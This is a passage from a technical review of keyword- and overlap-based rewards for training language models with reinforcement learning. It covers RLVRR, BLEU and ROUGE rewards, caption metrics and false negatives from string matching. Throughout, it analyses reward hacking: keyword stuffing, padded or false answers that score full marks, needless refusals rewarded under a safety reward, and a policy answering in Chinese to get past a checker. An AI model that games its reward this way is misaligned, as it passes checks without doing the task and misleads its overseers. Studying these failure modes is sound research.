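| General reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 rated the model clearly worse after training on ROUGE-L than before. For the 1.5B model, the percentage fell sharply, from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. Human raters, however, put the 3B models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore slightly above the starting model. They still preferred PrefBERT, and the table probably understates by how much, since PrefBERT's published overall figure is lower than its figure on each of the three datasets and may be an error. Both GPT-4 and the human raters therefore favored PrefBERT over the overlap rewards, but the claim that overlap rewards make models worse depends on GPT-4's ratings.

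The results of a third comparison fall between those of the other two. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) used GRPO to train models to write explanations and rated them with Elo, the system chess uses to turn wins and losses into ratings. The model trained with a ROUGE reward was rated 40 points above the baseline and 47 points below a model trained with an embedding-based reward. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 56% of comparisons with the baseline and lose about 57% of those with the embedding-based model. Adding ROUGE to the embedding reward lowered the rating by 12 points, which is close to no difference.

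Overlap scores are also a poor way to check whether overlap rewards worked. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared the overlap measures BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for spoken question answering. Training on a measure gave the best results on that measure, usually at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average score, but that average doesn't show which model a listener would find more helpful.

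### Why do the results for overlap rewards differ?

In Jiang and colleagues' runs, training with BLEU scored 5.0 points lower than training with the reward model for the 3B model and 5.7 lower for the 7B model, much larger gaps than in BLEUBERI. The choice of prompts is a likely reason. Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random, while BLEUBERI chose the hardest from a pool of 50,000, meaning those where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller BLEUBERI test with 1,000 prompts and the 7B model, training with BLEU on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. All of BLEUBERI's reward-model runs used hard prompts, so it is unclear whether random ones would have hurt the reward model as much.

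Jiang and colleagues also compared against a stronger reward model than BLEUBERI did. It was a later version from the same family and was first on a standard ranking at the time, whereas the version in BLEUBERI was eleventh.

The references differed even more. Nearly half of those in Chang and colleagues' pool came from people and the rest from models such as ChatGPT. When the team replaced these references with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model that writes at length, the average in the 1,000-prompt test fell from 45.3 to 34.6. Evidently, a good answer can be a poor reference for BLEU if it is much longer than anything the policy writes. Li and colleagues took their references from Reddit posts, an older OpenAI model and web documents. They note that the Reddit answers are casual and sometimes wrong, and GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 or higher to only 14.1% of the answers from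 a 3B model that simply imitated all these references. Rewarding a competent model for resembling such references can easily make its answers worse.

This suggests that the starting model matters too. Overlap rewards helped base models, which could learn a lot from almost any decent reference. The poor results in Li and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings came from models that already followed instructions, and in Jiang and colleagues' runs a BLEU reward also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 40.9 to 39.4. RLVRR raised that model's score to 46.3 with references from the same source. This is probably the best evidence that selecting keywords is better than comparing whole texts, because keyword selection lets a model that already writes well keep its own phrasing. The style reward may account for some of the difference, though, since the ablation covers only the 3B base model.

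The BLEU run in the 3B comparison had no separate style reward either. If adding one raised the score by 2.8 points, as it did in RLVRR, BLEU would reach 26.6, close to the 27.0 that random keywords achieved with a style reward. Nobody has run BLEU with a style reward, but this estimate is consistent with the idea that unselected words work much like general overlap and that good selection adds three or four points.

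### How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

The references for RLVRR came from GPT-4o-mini, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is from the same company. If the judge rates answers higher when they resemble its own, RLVRR would have an unfair advantage over the reward model, which never uses the references. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same references, so comparing RLVRR with it is safer.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the 3B model with references and keywords from Meta's open model Llama3-70B-Instruct. The average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, which was 0.6 above fine-tuning on 100,000 Llama answers but only 0.1 above the reward model's 28.8. Llama's references may be weaker, or the judge may favour answers in the style of OpenAI's models. The published results can't separate these explanations.

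IFEval provides a partial check because programs do all its scoring. With the 3B base model, RLVRR scored 37.7 on IFEval, compared with 32.8 for the reward model and 35.9 for the larger fine-tuning run. It also beat the reward model with the other starting models, so some of its advantage does not depend on the judge. But IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions, such as a required format, so a wrong explanation of why ice floats could still pass.

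Human ratings would help more, because GPT-4's ratings can differ from people's, but Jiang and colleagues report none. In Li and colleagues' ratings, GPT-4 ranked the policy trained with the general reward model first among the 3B models, while people ranked it below the untrained one, mainly because its answers averaged 710 words. Chang and colleagues had two co-authors compare 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a model trained with BLEU and one from a model trained with a reward model. Counting ties, one annotator found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in 47.5% of pairs. The annotators' agreement was only fair. The result is consistent with the two rewards being about equal, but it isn't evidence about keyword rewards in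 particular.

All the models in the RLVRR experiments date from 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters. A policy that writes better than its references would have less to gain from their keywords, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. No independent replication of RLVRR seems to have appeared. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) offers the closest outside comparison. It compared its own models, trained with a strong reward model, with published models trained on BLEU or checklists, and concluded that the reward model was the better signal. However, these were finished models from different projects, so they differed in more than the reward, and none had been trained on ordered keywords.

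## How can a model raise keyword coverage without answering better?

A keyword check tests whether certain words appear, so an answer can pass it without making the statements those words stand for. The best-known trick is keyword stuffing, which means including rewarded words only to raise the score. Depending on the scoring formula, repetition, guessing or fluent falsehoods can also score well.

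### Four bad answers to the ice question

Each of these bad answers contains all five keywords from the ice reference.

- A bare list: "Less dense, hydrogen bonds, open lattice, expands, freezes."
- The same list three times in a row.
- A false answer: "Ice is not less dense than liquid water. Hydrogen bonds never hold its molecules in an open lattice, and water never expands as it freezes."
- A string of guesses: "Ice floats because of trapped air, salt, surface tension, air pressure, covalent bonds, ionic bonds, hydrogen bonds, a closed lattice or an open lattice. It may be warmer, colder, lighter, more dense or less dense, and when water freezes it shrinks, expands or stays the same size."

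The table compares them with the honest but incomplete answer from the first example, "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it and floats." The style column uses the three checks from the earlier RLVRR example, with half the weight on the length check (15 to 40 words). The total is the average of ordered matching and style.

| Answer | Direct matching | Ordered matching | Style | RLVRR total |
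|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| List three times | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| False answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of guesses | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Honest, omits structure | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Direct matching gives every bad answer full marks. If these five answers formed a GRPO group, the honest one would get an advantage of −2.0 and each bad one +0.5, so the update would make the only useful answer less likely.

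Ordered matching penalizes the repetition. The tripled list has three times as many keyword occurrences as the reference for every key point, so each point scores 1/3. However, the penalty applies only when a rollout has more occurrences than the reference. An answer that uses "hydrogen bonds" twice and never mentions the lattice gets 1/2 for structure, the same as if it used the phrase once. Repetition can also go unpenalized when there are several references, because RLVRR keeps the best score for each key point and each comparison counts only that reference's own keywords. If one reference has "less dense" and another has "lower density", a rollout can use both phrases and still get 1 for density.

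Direct matching doesn't penalize guessing, because adding text can never lower the score. A term with a one-in-ten chance of being one of the five keywords adds an expected 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the score. Ordered matching hardly changes this, because its search patterns match only the listed keywords, so wrong guesses such as "surface tension" don't enter the sequence. The string of guesses scores 0.5 for expansion only because "freezes" comes before "expands", and a true sentence with the words in that order would score the same. The length check does limit the guessing, because the answer has 47 words.

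The bare list loses reward only for being too short. Adding seven words, such as "Keywords for this question about floating ice:", would bring it to 15 words and a total of 1.00. Then only the separate penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model would discourage the list, because that copy would rarely write such an answer.

None of these terms detects the false answer, which has the same number of words as the reference. The complete true answer also gets 1, so the reward doesn't push the policy to turn true statements into false ones. The risk is greater when the policy can't produce the correct explanation, because it can still get full reward for fluent, wrong sentences that contain the right keywords.

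Direct matching therefore catches none of the four flaws, while ordered matching catches repetition and, more or less by accident, some guessing. Padding has to be caught by the length check, and broken prose by the drift penalty. With RLVRR's full reward, the honest answer in the same group of five would get an advantage of +0.40, and the two lists and the guesses would get negative advantages. But the false answer would get +1.74, and correcting that requires a check on meaning.

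### Counting keywords in RLVRR

Jiang and colleagues replaced ordered matching in the reward with the percentage of keywords that appear in the rollout, then trained the 3B base model again. Its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward.

| Content reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
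| Ordered matching | 23.7 | 35.3 | 7.6 | 37.7 | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| Direct matching | 10.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 17.8 |
| None (style only) | 9.6 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 28.6 | 35.5 | 18.1 |

The lower two rows are within two points of each other on every benchmark, so rewarding a simple keyword count worked about as well as not rewarding content. The scoring formula also mattered more than the choice of keywords. Random words scored with ordered matching averaged 27.0, far above the average for well-chosen keywords scored by a simple count.

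Jiang and colleagues say direct matching failed because it ignores keyword order and encourages the model to write very long answers that include more keywords. The second reason is a case of reward hacking and fits the worked scores, but the experiment can't separate the two because it removed the order requirement and the penalty on repetition together. It also gave equal weight to each keyword instead of each key point. A useful test would match keywords in any order but still divide by the longer of the two counts, which would keep the penalty on repetition. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test, the length of the direct-matching model's answers, or an example answer.

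 Repetition seems the likelier culprit, because long answers tend to repeat their keywords, and dividing by the longer count therefore also limits length.

It is also unclear why the policy learned to write such long answers, because the style reward was apparently still in place. In the ice example, failing the length check lowers the total reward by 0.25, so making an answer long enough to fail increases the total only if coverage rises by more than 50 percentage points. With a length weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a rise of more than 20 points would be enough. The result may therefore depend on how much weight GPT-4o-mini gave to length and how wide a range of lengths its checks accepted.

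With ordered matching, answers grew longer early in training, then shortened and levelled off. With the learned reward model, they stayed long. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence that RLVRR resists reward hacking. It is evidence against padding, though the length checks may be partly responsible, but answer length is little help in detecting false statements.

They also print several models' answers to a question about whether Facebook had changed its name. The model trained with BLEU answered no, then described an October 2021 announcement about a new brand name that the company had not yet disclosed. The company had actually become Meta Platforms. Like the false ice answer, this one has much of the right vocabulary but gets the fact wrong. A keyword such as "Meta Platforms" would have exposed the error, while "October 2021" or "brand name" would have given the answer credit. The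 developers chose this single example, but it suggests that distinctive names make safer keywords than general terms.

### Earlier cases in summaries and captions

Researchers met the same problem when they first used overlap measures as rewards. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. After ordinary training on reference summaries, the model scored 38.30 on ROUGE-1 (overlap in single words) and 35.49 on ROUGE-L. Reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward raised these scores to 41.16 and 39.08. But *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that human raters placed the summaries from ROUGE-L training at the low end for readability and relevance. It suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies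 ROUGE's flaws, because the model may raise its score by giving up some of what it learned about language in ordinary training.

Paulus and colleagues had anticipated that a model could game ROUGE, so they also trained on a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_mixed = γ × L_rl + (1 − γ) × L_ml

L_rl is the reinforcement learning loss, L_ml is the loss for imitating the reference, and γ sets the balance between them. The mixed model scored 39.87 on ROUGE-1, 1.29 points below the model trained on ROUGE alone, but its summaries were more readable. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, the mixed model scored only 0.19 points lower. Anyone who chose between the models by ROUGE-1 would have picked the one with less readable summaries.

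A closer parallel to key points is SPICE, a measure of image caption quality that converts captions into graphs of what they describe and compares the graphs. Because SPICE agreed well with human ratings of ordinary captions, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried it as a reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, and got long, detailed captions full of repeated phrases. Sentence structure has almost no effect on a SPICE score, so a caption could score higher by adding detail even if it read badly.

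Liu and colleagues set two requirements for a caption measure that also apply to coverage rewards. The measure should give high scores to the captions that people consider good, and to no others. Failing the first requirement produces false negatives, and failing the second produces false positives. SPICE met the first but not the second. A test on ordinary captions can miss false positives, because few people write the strange captions that an optimised model produces. The team then trained on the equally weighted sum of SPICE and CIDEr, which compares word sequences with human captions, and raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from training on the older measures.

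### Rewarded words without a keyword list

A model can also stuff its answers with words when the reward contains no explicit list of them. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Their reward combined a length target, a check on format and repetition, and a reward model for writing quality trained on human preferences.

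This reward model gave slightly higher scores to texts with certain sophisticated-sounding terms. The policy sometimes inserted these terms where the meaning didn't require them, which made a text sound more expert without adding depth. It also used stock openings such as "Early morning..." and repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length. Those changes let the repeated passages avoid a penalty on overlapping sentences, much as alternating between "less dense" and "lower density" would avoid a count of exact repetitions.

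Wu and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened. They report that stronger repetition checks removed most, but not all, of the common cases. The trained model still did well in human comparisons with two larger models, so stuffing can coexist with real improvement. The case also weakens one argument for replacing keyword lists with learned reward models, because a learned model can also give higher scores to particular words, and there is no list of those words to check beforehand.

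### Keyword checks for questions about images

The most detailed measurements come from a July 2026 paper, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each task paired an image with a question, and the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained the models using GRPO with one of three rewards.

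The outcome-only reward is based on whether the model refused. It gives +3 for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it, and +1.5 for answering a harmless question and −1.5 for refusing it. The penalty for answering a risky question is twice the penalty for refusing a harmless one, so refusing is the better policy when it is unclear whether a question is risky.

The answer-aware reward halves the weight of a slightly smaller refusal score and adds a keyword term:

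k = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

The reward matches words directly, without selecting keywords. Every distinct word in the reference counts, even "the", and order doesn't matter. Because of the square root, the first matches add more than later ones, so covering a quarter of the words earns 1.5, half the maximum.

The evidence-aware reward keeps both terms and adds two more. A larger model first lists about 19 visible things for each image. The policy then gains reward for mentioning them and loses reward for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. All three rewards also include a small penalty for length and one for heavy repetition.

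A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged each answer for reward hacking. Its instructions define hacking as ignoring the question, refusing needlessly, giving a stock refusal, being too cautious to help, or looking safe instead of being correct. The table gives the percentage of answers to clearly harmless or clearly risky questions that it classified as hacking.

| Training reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
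|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus reference keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus keyword check for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Adding the reference keywords lowered the rate at every size. The refusal scores changed at the same time and may account for some of the drop, but the keyword term probably accounts for most of it. Under the outcome-only scores, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance that a question is risky exceeds 33%, and the revised scores raise that threshold only to 36%. The keyword term directly favours a real answer to a harmless question, because a stock refusal contains few of the reference's words.

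This result need not contradict the failure of direct matching in RLVRR, because the two experiments measured different things. Most of Yao and colleagues' criteria concern refusals, so a helpful-looking answer full of reference words might not count as hacking. Their length penalty of 0.01 per word also discourages guessing. Suppose the reference has 60 distinct words and the response already covers 15. One more match adds about 0.05 to the reward, so an extra word raises the expected reward only if its chance of matching is above about one in five.

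In a separate comparison, the same large model scored each answer from 0 to 10 against one from the model before reinforcement learning. At 2B, the average fell by 0.98 points with the outcome-only reward and rose by 0.21 with reference keywords. Even so, 40.0% of individual answers got worse at 2B, and 26.4% did at 32B.

The second keyword check instead raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points at the four model sizes. At 2B the increase is about seven answers out of 320, which means little by itself, but hacking rose at every size. When the test included borderline questions, the check raised the 2B rate from 30.6% to 36.7%, or about 31 answers out of 512. Yao and colleagues explain that the policy could satisfy the check by naming objects in the image without using them to answer. That is plausible, but the penalty for unlisted words changed too. This penalty applies even to correct descriptions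 that use other words, so naming listed objects is safer than explaining anything. The experiment doesn't show which of the two terms caused the increase.

Yao and colleagues also tried a judge that decides whether the response is grounded in the image. On questions about charts, adding this judge to the answer-aware reward lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check determines whether visual evidence helps. However, they did not run this test on the safety questions, and the judge replaced both keyword-based evidence terms. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, was both the judge during training and the measure of hacking afterwards, so the policy may partly have learned to write what this model scores highly. A fair comparison would use both checks on the same questions and a different model for the final measurement.

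The study also includes an extreme keyword reward, which gives +5 for one exact refusal phrase, smaller credit for similar wording and −1 for most other responses. Hacking rates were between 48% and 53% with GRPO, depending on model size, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts scores +5 and the rest score −1, the +5 rollout has an advantage of 6 under RLOO but 2.65 under GRPO, and the GRPO advantage would still be 2.65 if that rollout scored only −0.9. This can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had a hacking rate of 67.2% at 2B and 45.5% at 8B.

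### When does stuffing take hold?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from a company that offers model training, studies how a model learns to stuff its answers with a rewarded word. The researchers gave a model with one billion parameters a visible writing task and secretly added a reward for one arbitrary word:

combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

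The hidden reward has weight w and is 1 if the word appears and 0 if not. The prompt never mentions this reward. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
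| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

A policy can only learn to use a word that it sometimes produces by chance, because GRPO and similar methods need a difference between rollouts. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that earn it. When p is 0.16%, the variance is only 0.0016, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the rollouts contain the word. This accounts for what Prime Intellect observed with another word, "silver". Its rarity delayed the stuffing but didn't prevent it, so a long flat phase was followed by a rapid rise over about 20 steps and then saturation.

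The exact ranking of the rare words is less certain. All six starting percentages match counts from a sample of 640 stories. If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. Prime Intellect also reports only one result per condition and mentions no repeat runs or random seeds.

To learn how the visible task affects keyword stuffing, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" while the model followed up to nine explicit writing rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences.

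| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All rules, average score | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven rules, average score | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model began stuffing the hidden word into its answers sooner when the visible task was too hard for it or already solved. In both cases the visible reward hardly differed between rollouts, so the hidden word determined which rollouts the update favoured. Forbidding the letter "v" made the problem worse, even though "silver" breaks that rule, because the rule made the visible task so hard that the model lost little reward by using the word.

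The contrast is not very sharp. The two runs with partial credit differ by 19 steps, while one of them differs by only 7 from the run on a task the model had already solved. In every condition, "silver" appeared in half the answers within 100 steps. Each condition was run only once, so the slowest result may be partly due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the mechanism than for any particular level of difficulty as a safeguard.

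Warnings in the prompt did not help either. The 1B model reached the takeoff point at step 64 with no extra instruction, and at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. A 3B model reached it at step 66 without the warning and step 53 with it. Prime Intellect hypothesizes that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "do not".

Stuffing can be hard to spot because the model may change the rest of the text to suit the keyword. When using "Tuesday" earned the reward, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model apparently moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. "Copper" caused almost no shift, since a forest story can include a copper key. Keywords from a reference answer are more like "copper" than "Tuesday",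 so a stuffed answer may look natural.

These words were arbitrary, however, whereas coverage keywords come from a good answer to the question. Using them is often part of answering well, so at first, pursuing the reward also tends to improve the answer. The keywords also change with every prompt, and RLVRR trains on each prompt only once, so the policy has little chance to memorise them. It can learn only habits that work across prompts, such as writing at length, listing related terms or naming every object in an image. Yao and colleagues trained for five passes over 649 prompts, which left more room for memorisation.

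A coverage reward can still create the conditions that sped up stuffing in these runs. Once the policy includes all the key points it can produce, its rollouts differ little in real content. The remaining reward comes from keywords it can match only by chance, and any rollout that contains one gets a positive advantage.

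## How often does string matching reject a correct paraphrase?

A correct answer can fail a keyword check completely. For example, a reply to the ice question might read, "Frozen water takes up more room than the same mass of liquid, because bonding between molecules pushes them into a roomy crystal." This makes all three key points, although a strict marker might want "hydrogen" before "bonding". But it contains none of the five keywords, so direct matching and ordered matching both give it 0.

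Suppose the other three rollouts in its group score 1, 1 and 0.83, where the 0.83 belongs to the answer that names the lattice before the bonds. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30 for those three and −1.71 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase gets the largest push in the group, which makes it less likely, and a wrong answer with no keywords would get the same advantage.

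RLVRR's style reward wouldn't soften this. If all four rollouts pass every style check, the totals are 1, 1, 0.92 and, for the paraphrase, 0.5. The paraphrase's advantage is still −1.71, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group and then halving the results doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

### Why a keyword goes missing

A keyword can be absent from a correct answer for several reasons, and some are much easier to fix than others.

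| Cause | In the reference | In the answer | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | expands | expanding | Stemming |
| Synonym | expands | swells | Synonym list or another reference |
| Abbreviation | hydrogen bonds | H-bonds | List of abbreviations |
| Reordering | open lattice | a lattice that is open | Pattern that allows gaps and either order |
| Restatement | less dense | takes up more room than the same mass of liquid | Another reference, if it happens to use the same words |
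| Another language | less dense | weniger dicht (German) | Keywords in that language |

Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so "expands" and "expanding" both become "expand". It takes little compute and is mostly safe, but it usually misses irregular forms such as "frozen". A dictionary would match "frozen" to "freezes", and the paraphrase would earn half of the expansion point, or 0.17 overall. That barely fixes the problem, because "frozen" only describes the water's state.

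Synonym lists catch more paraphrases, but the right synonyms depend on the question. "Swells" is a fair substitute for "expands" here, but "lighter" is a poor substitute for "less dense", because an iceberg is heavier than a glass of water. Each keyword therefore needs a list written for its context, and with thousands of prompts, a language model will write those lists.

Language models are bad at listing all the words that fit a given meaning. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a definition with an example sentence and asked for every English word that fits. They compared the answers with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. A three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model listed 23% of the WordNet synonyms, and the 72-billion-parameter version listed 58%.

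Asking a model to review the list doesn't help much either. When the researchers added two wrong words to a complete list, a 14-billion-parameter reviewer caught 86% of them. When they removed two correct words instead, it restored only 15%, because the reviewer has to think of a missing word without seeing it on the page. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete. A synonym list for a reward will probably have the same gaps, and each added word that doesn't fit creates a new false positive.

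Additional references can match some restatements by chance. The second ice reference from the earlier example had the keyword "more room" for the expansion point, and the paraphrase contains those words, so its score rises from 0 to 0.33. The score of the answer that names the lattice first also rises, from 0.83 to 1. The group's rewards are now 1, 1, 1 and 0.33, and the paraphrase's advantage is −1.73, slightly worse than before. Under GRPO, a partial repair helps little if the other rollouts still score higher.

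Restatement is the hardest case because it can change both the grammar and the point of comparison. "Liquid water packs more mass into the same volume" also means that ice is less dense, but it describes the water instead of the ice. A program can't derive such sentences from "less dense", and no list can include them all.

### Error rates on short answers

The best measurements of how often string matching rejects correct answers come from mathematics, where the answer is usually a number or a short expression. These answers vary in wording far less than prose does, so the rates don't carry over to key points, but they give some idea of how often string rules fail on a fairly easy task.

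*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and a widely used rule-based program checked the final answers. Two language models then re-examined the 226,000 answers the program rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found only one mistake.

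That 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the program rejected. With four answers to each of 250,000 problems, there were about a million answers, of which the program didn't reject about 774,000. If nearly all of those were correct, the false-negative rate was about 10%, since the 87,000 correct answers it rejected are about a tenth of 87,000 plus 774,000.

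The causes of these errors matter more for paraphrase than their rate does. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors that the rules made on mathematics answers into seven broad classes. The most common was a difference in language, especially where the reference or the answer contained ordinary words. Differences in formatting and notation came next, such as when one answer gave an interval and the other an inequality.

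Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers, also on short mathematical answers. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but the checkers accepted on average only 86% of the correct answers. On the hardest of the four mathematics datasets, this average fell to 78%. On general science questions, whose answers are more varied, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers. The team used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000.

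Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers missed more correct answers when the answers came from a stronger model. They explain that only stronger models solve the complicated problems, whose answers are harder to match. The same could easily happen with key points, since a better writer has more ways to express an idea.

A smaller test found a similar rate for mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This is exactly 52 out of 500, which suggests the percentage is of all answers. If so, the checker rejected more than 10.4% of the correct answers.

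The widest range comes from the audit of mathematics checkers mentioned at the start, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), in which the most and least tolerant configurations differed by about 41 points. Xin rewrote correct answers using rules that guaranteed each rewrite meant the same as the original. For one common configuration, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of the pairs.

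Xin's audit tests formatting more than paraphrase, and real models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates. Many of the failures also wouldn't affect a keyword search. A pattern that looks for "less dense" anywhere in an answer matches whether or not a full stop follows, though it might miss "less-dense". The audit still has a lesson for keyword rewards: small decisions about matching can change the error rate by tens of percentage points, so a paper that reports a keyword reward should also publish its patterns.

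String matching may do better on key points in prose because keywords are short, can appear anywhere, and are in many cases names or technical terms that a good answer can hardly avoid. It may also do worse, because an explanation has to pass several checks instead of one. If correct answers use the reference's wording for each keyword 90% of the time, independently, only 59% of them will contain all five ice keywords, and the rest will lose some reward. The loss for any one answer tends to be small, since the average direct-matching score is still 0.9.

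### Random errors and repeated ones

How much harm these errors do depends on which answers they hit. Cai and colleagues use a simple model of a faulty check. Let R* be the reward that a perfect check would give, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be the reward that the policy actually receives. If the false-positive rate is ρ₀ and the false-negative rate is ρ₁, the expected reward is

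E[R | R*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R*

If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₀ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ₁, a wrong answer earns ρ₀ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₁. The policy learns from the difference, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant ρ₀ drops out and the errors only scale the signal, though dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. With no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, the signal keeps 0.896 of its strength. It disappears when the two error rates add up to 1, and above that, training favors wrong answers.

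On this account, a moderate number of false negatives should make training somewhat longer but lead to about the same result. Some experiments with artificial errors support this. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the trainers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But a Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped.

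The model assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on what the answer contains, and in that case they treat ρ₀ and ρ₁ as averages. Paraphrase violates the equal-chance assumption about as badly as possible, because a string check is deterministic. It accepts "less dense" every time and rejects "takes up more room than the same mass of liquid" every time, so the false-negative rate is 0 for the first wording and 1 for the second.

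Consider ten rollouts that all make the density point correctly, eight with "less dense" and two with the longer phrase. For simplicity, score only this point. A perfect check would give all ten the same reward and the policy would learn nothing, which is the right result. String matching gives eight rewards of 1 and two of 0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the eight get an advantage of +0.5 and the two paraphrases get −2.0. In general, if a share q of such a group uses the rejected wording, each of those rollouts gets

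A = −√((1 − q)/q)

which is −1 when half the group uses it and −3 when one rollout in ten does. The rarer the wording, the harder the update pushes against each instance of it, although there are then fewer instances to push against.

String matching rejects the same wording every time, so its errors always push the policy in the same direction, whereas random errors would hit "less dense" in some groups and the longer phrase in others, and would favour neither over many groups. As training continues, the rejected wording should become rarer, the average reward should rise, and the measured false-negative rate should fall. Anyone watching those numbers could conclude that the check had improved, when in fact the policy had stopped producing the correct answers that the check rejects.

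A correction for the average error rate doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues propose replacing R with (R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). If ρ₀ is 0 and ρ₁ is 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.25 and a rejected one gets 0. The average over all correct answers is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is the right value. But the two paraphrases in the example still get 0 however often they appear, because the correction uses only the observed reward, which is the same for a rejected paraphrase as for a wrong answer.

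### What false negatives cost in training

The harm from rejecting a correct paraphrase depends partly on whether the policy can switch to a wording that the check accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to earn the reward by answering in Chinese, an odd result for a user. For the ice question, switching to "less dense" would do readers very little harm, since it is the usual term and arguably the clearest. The harm would be greater if the prompt asked for an explanation for a small child and the reference used textbook vocabulary.

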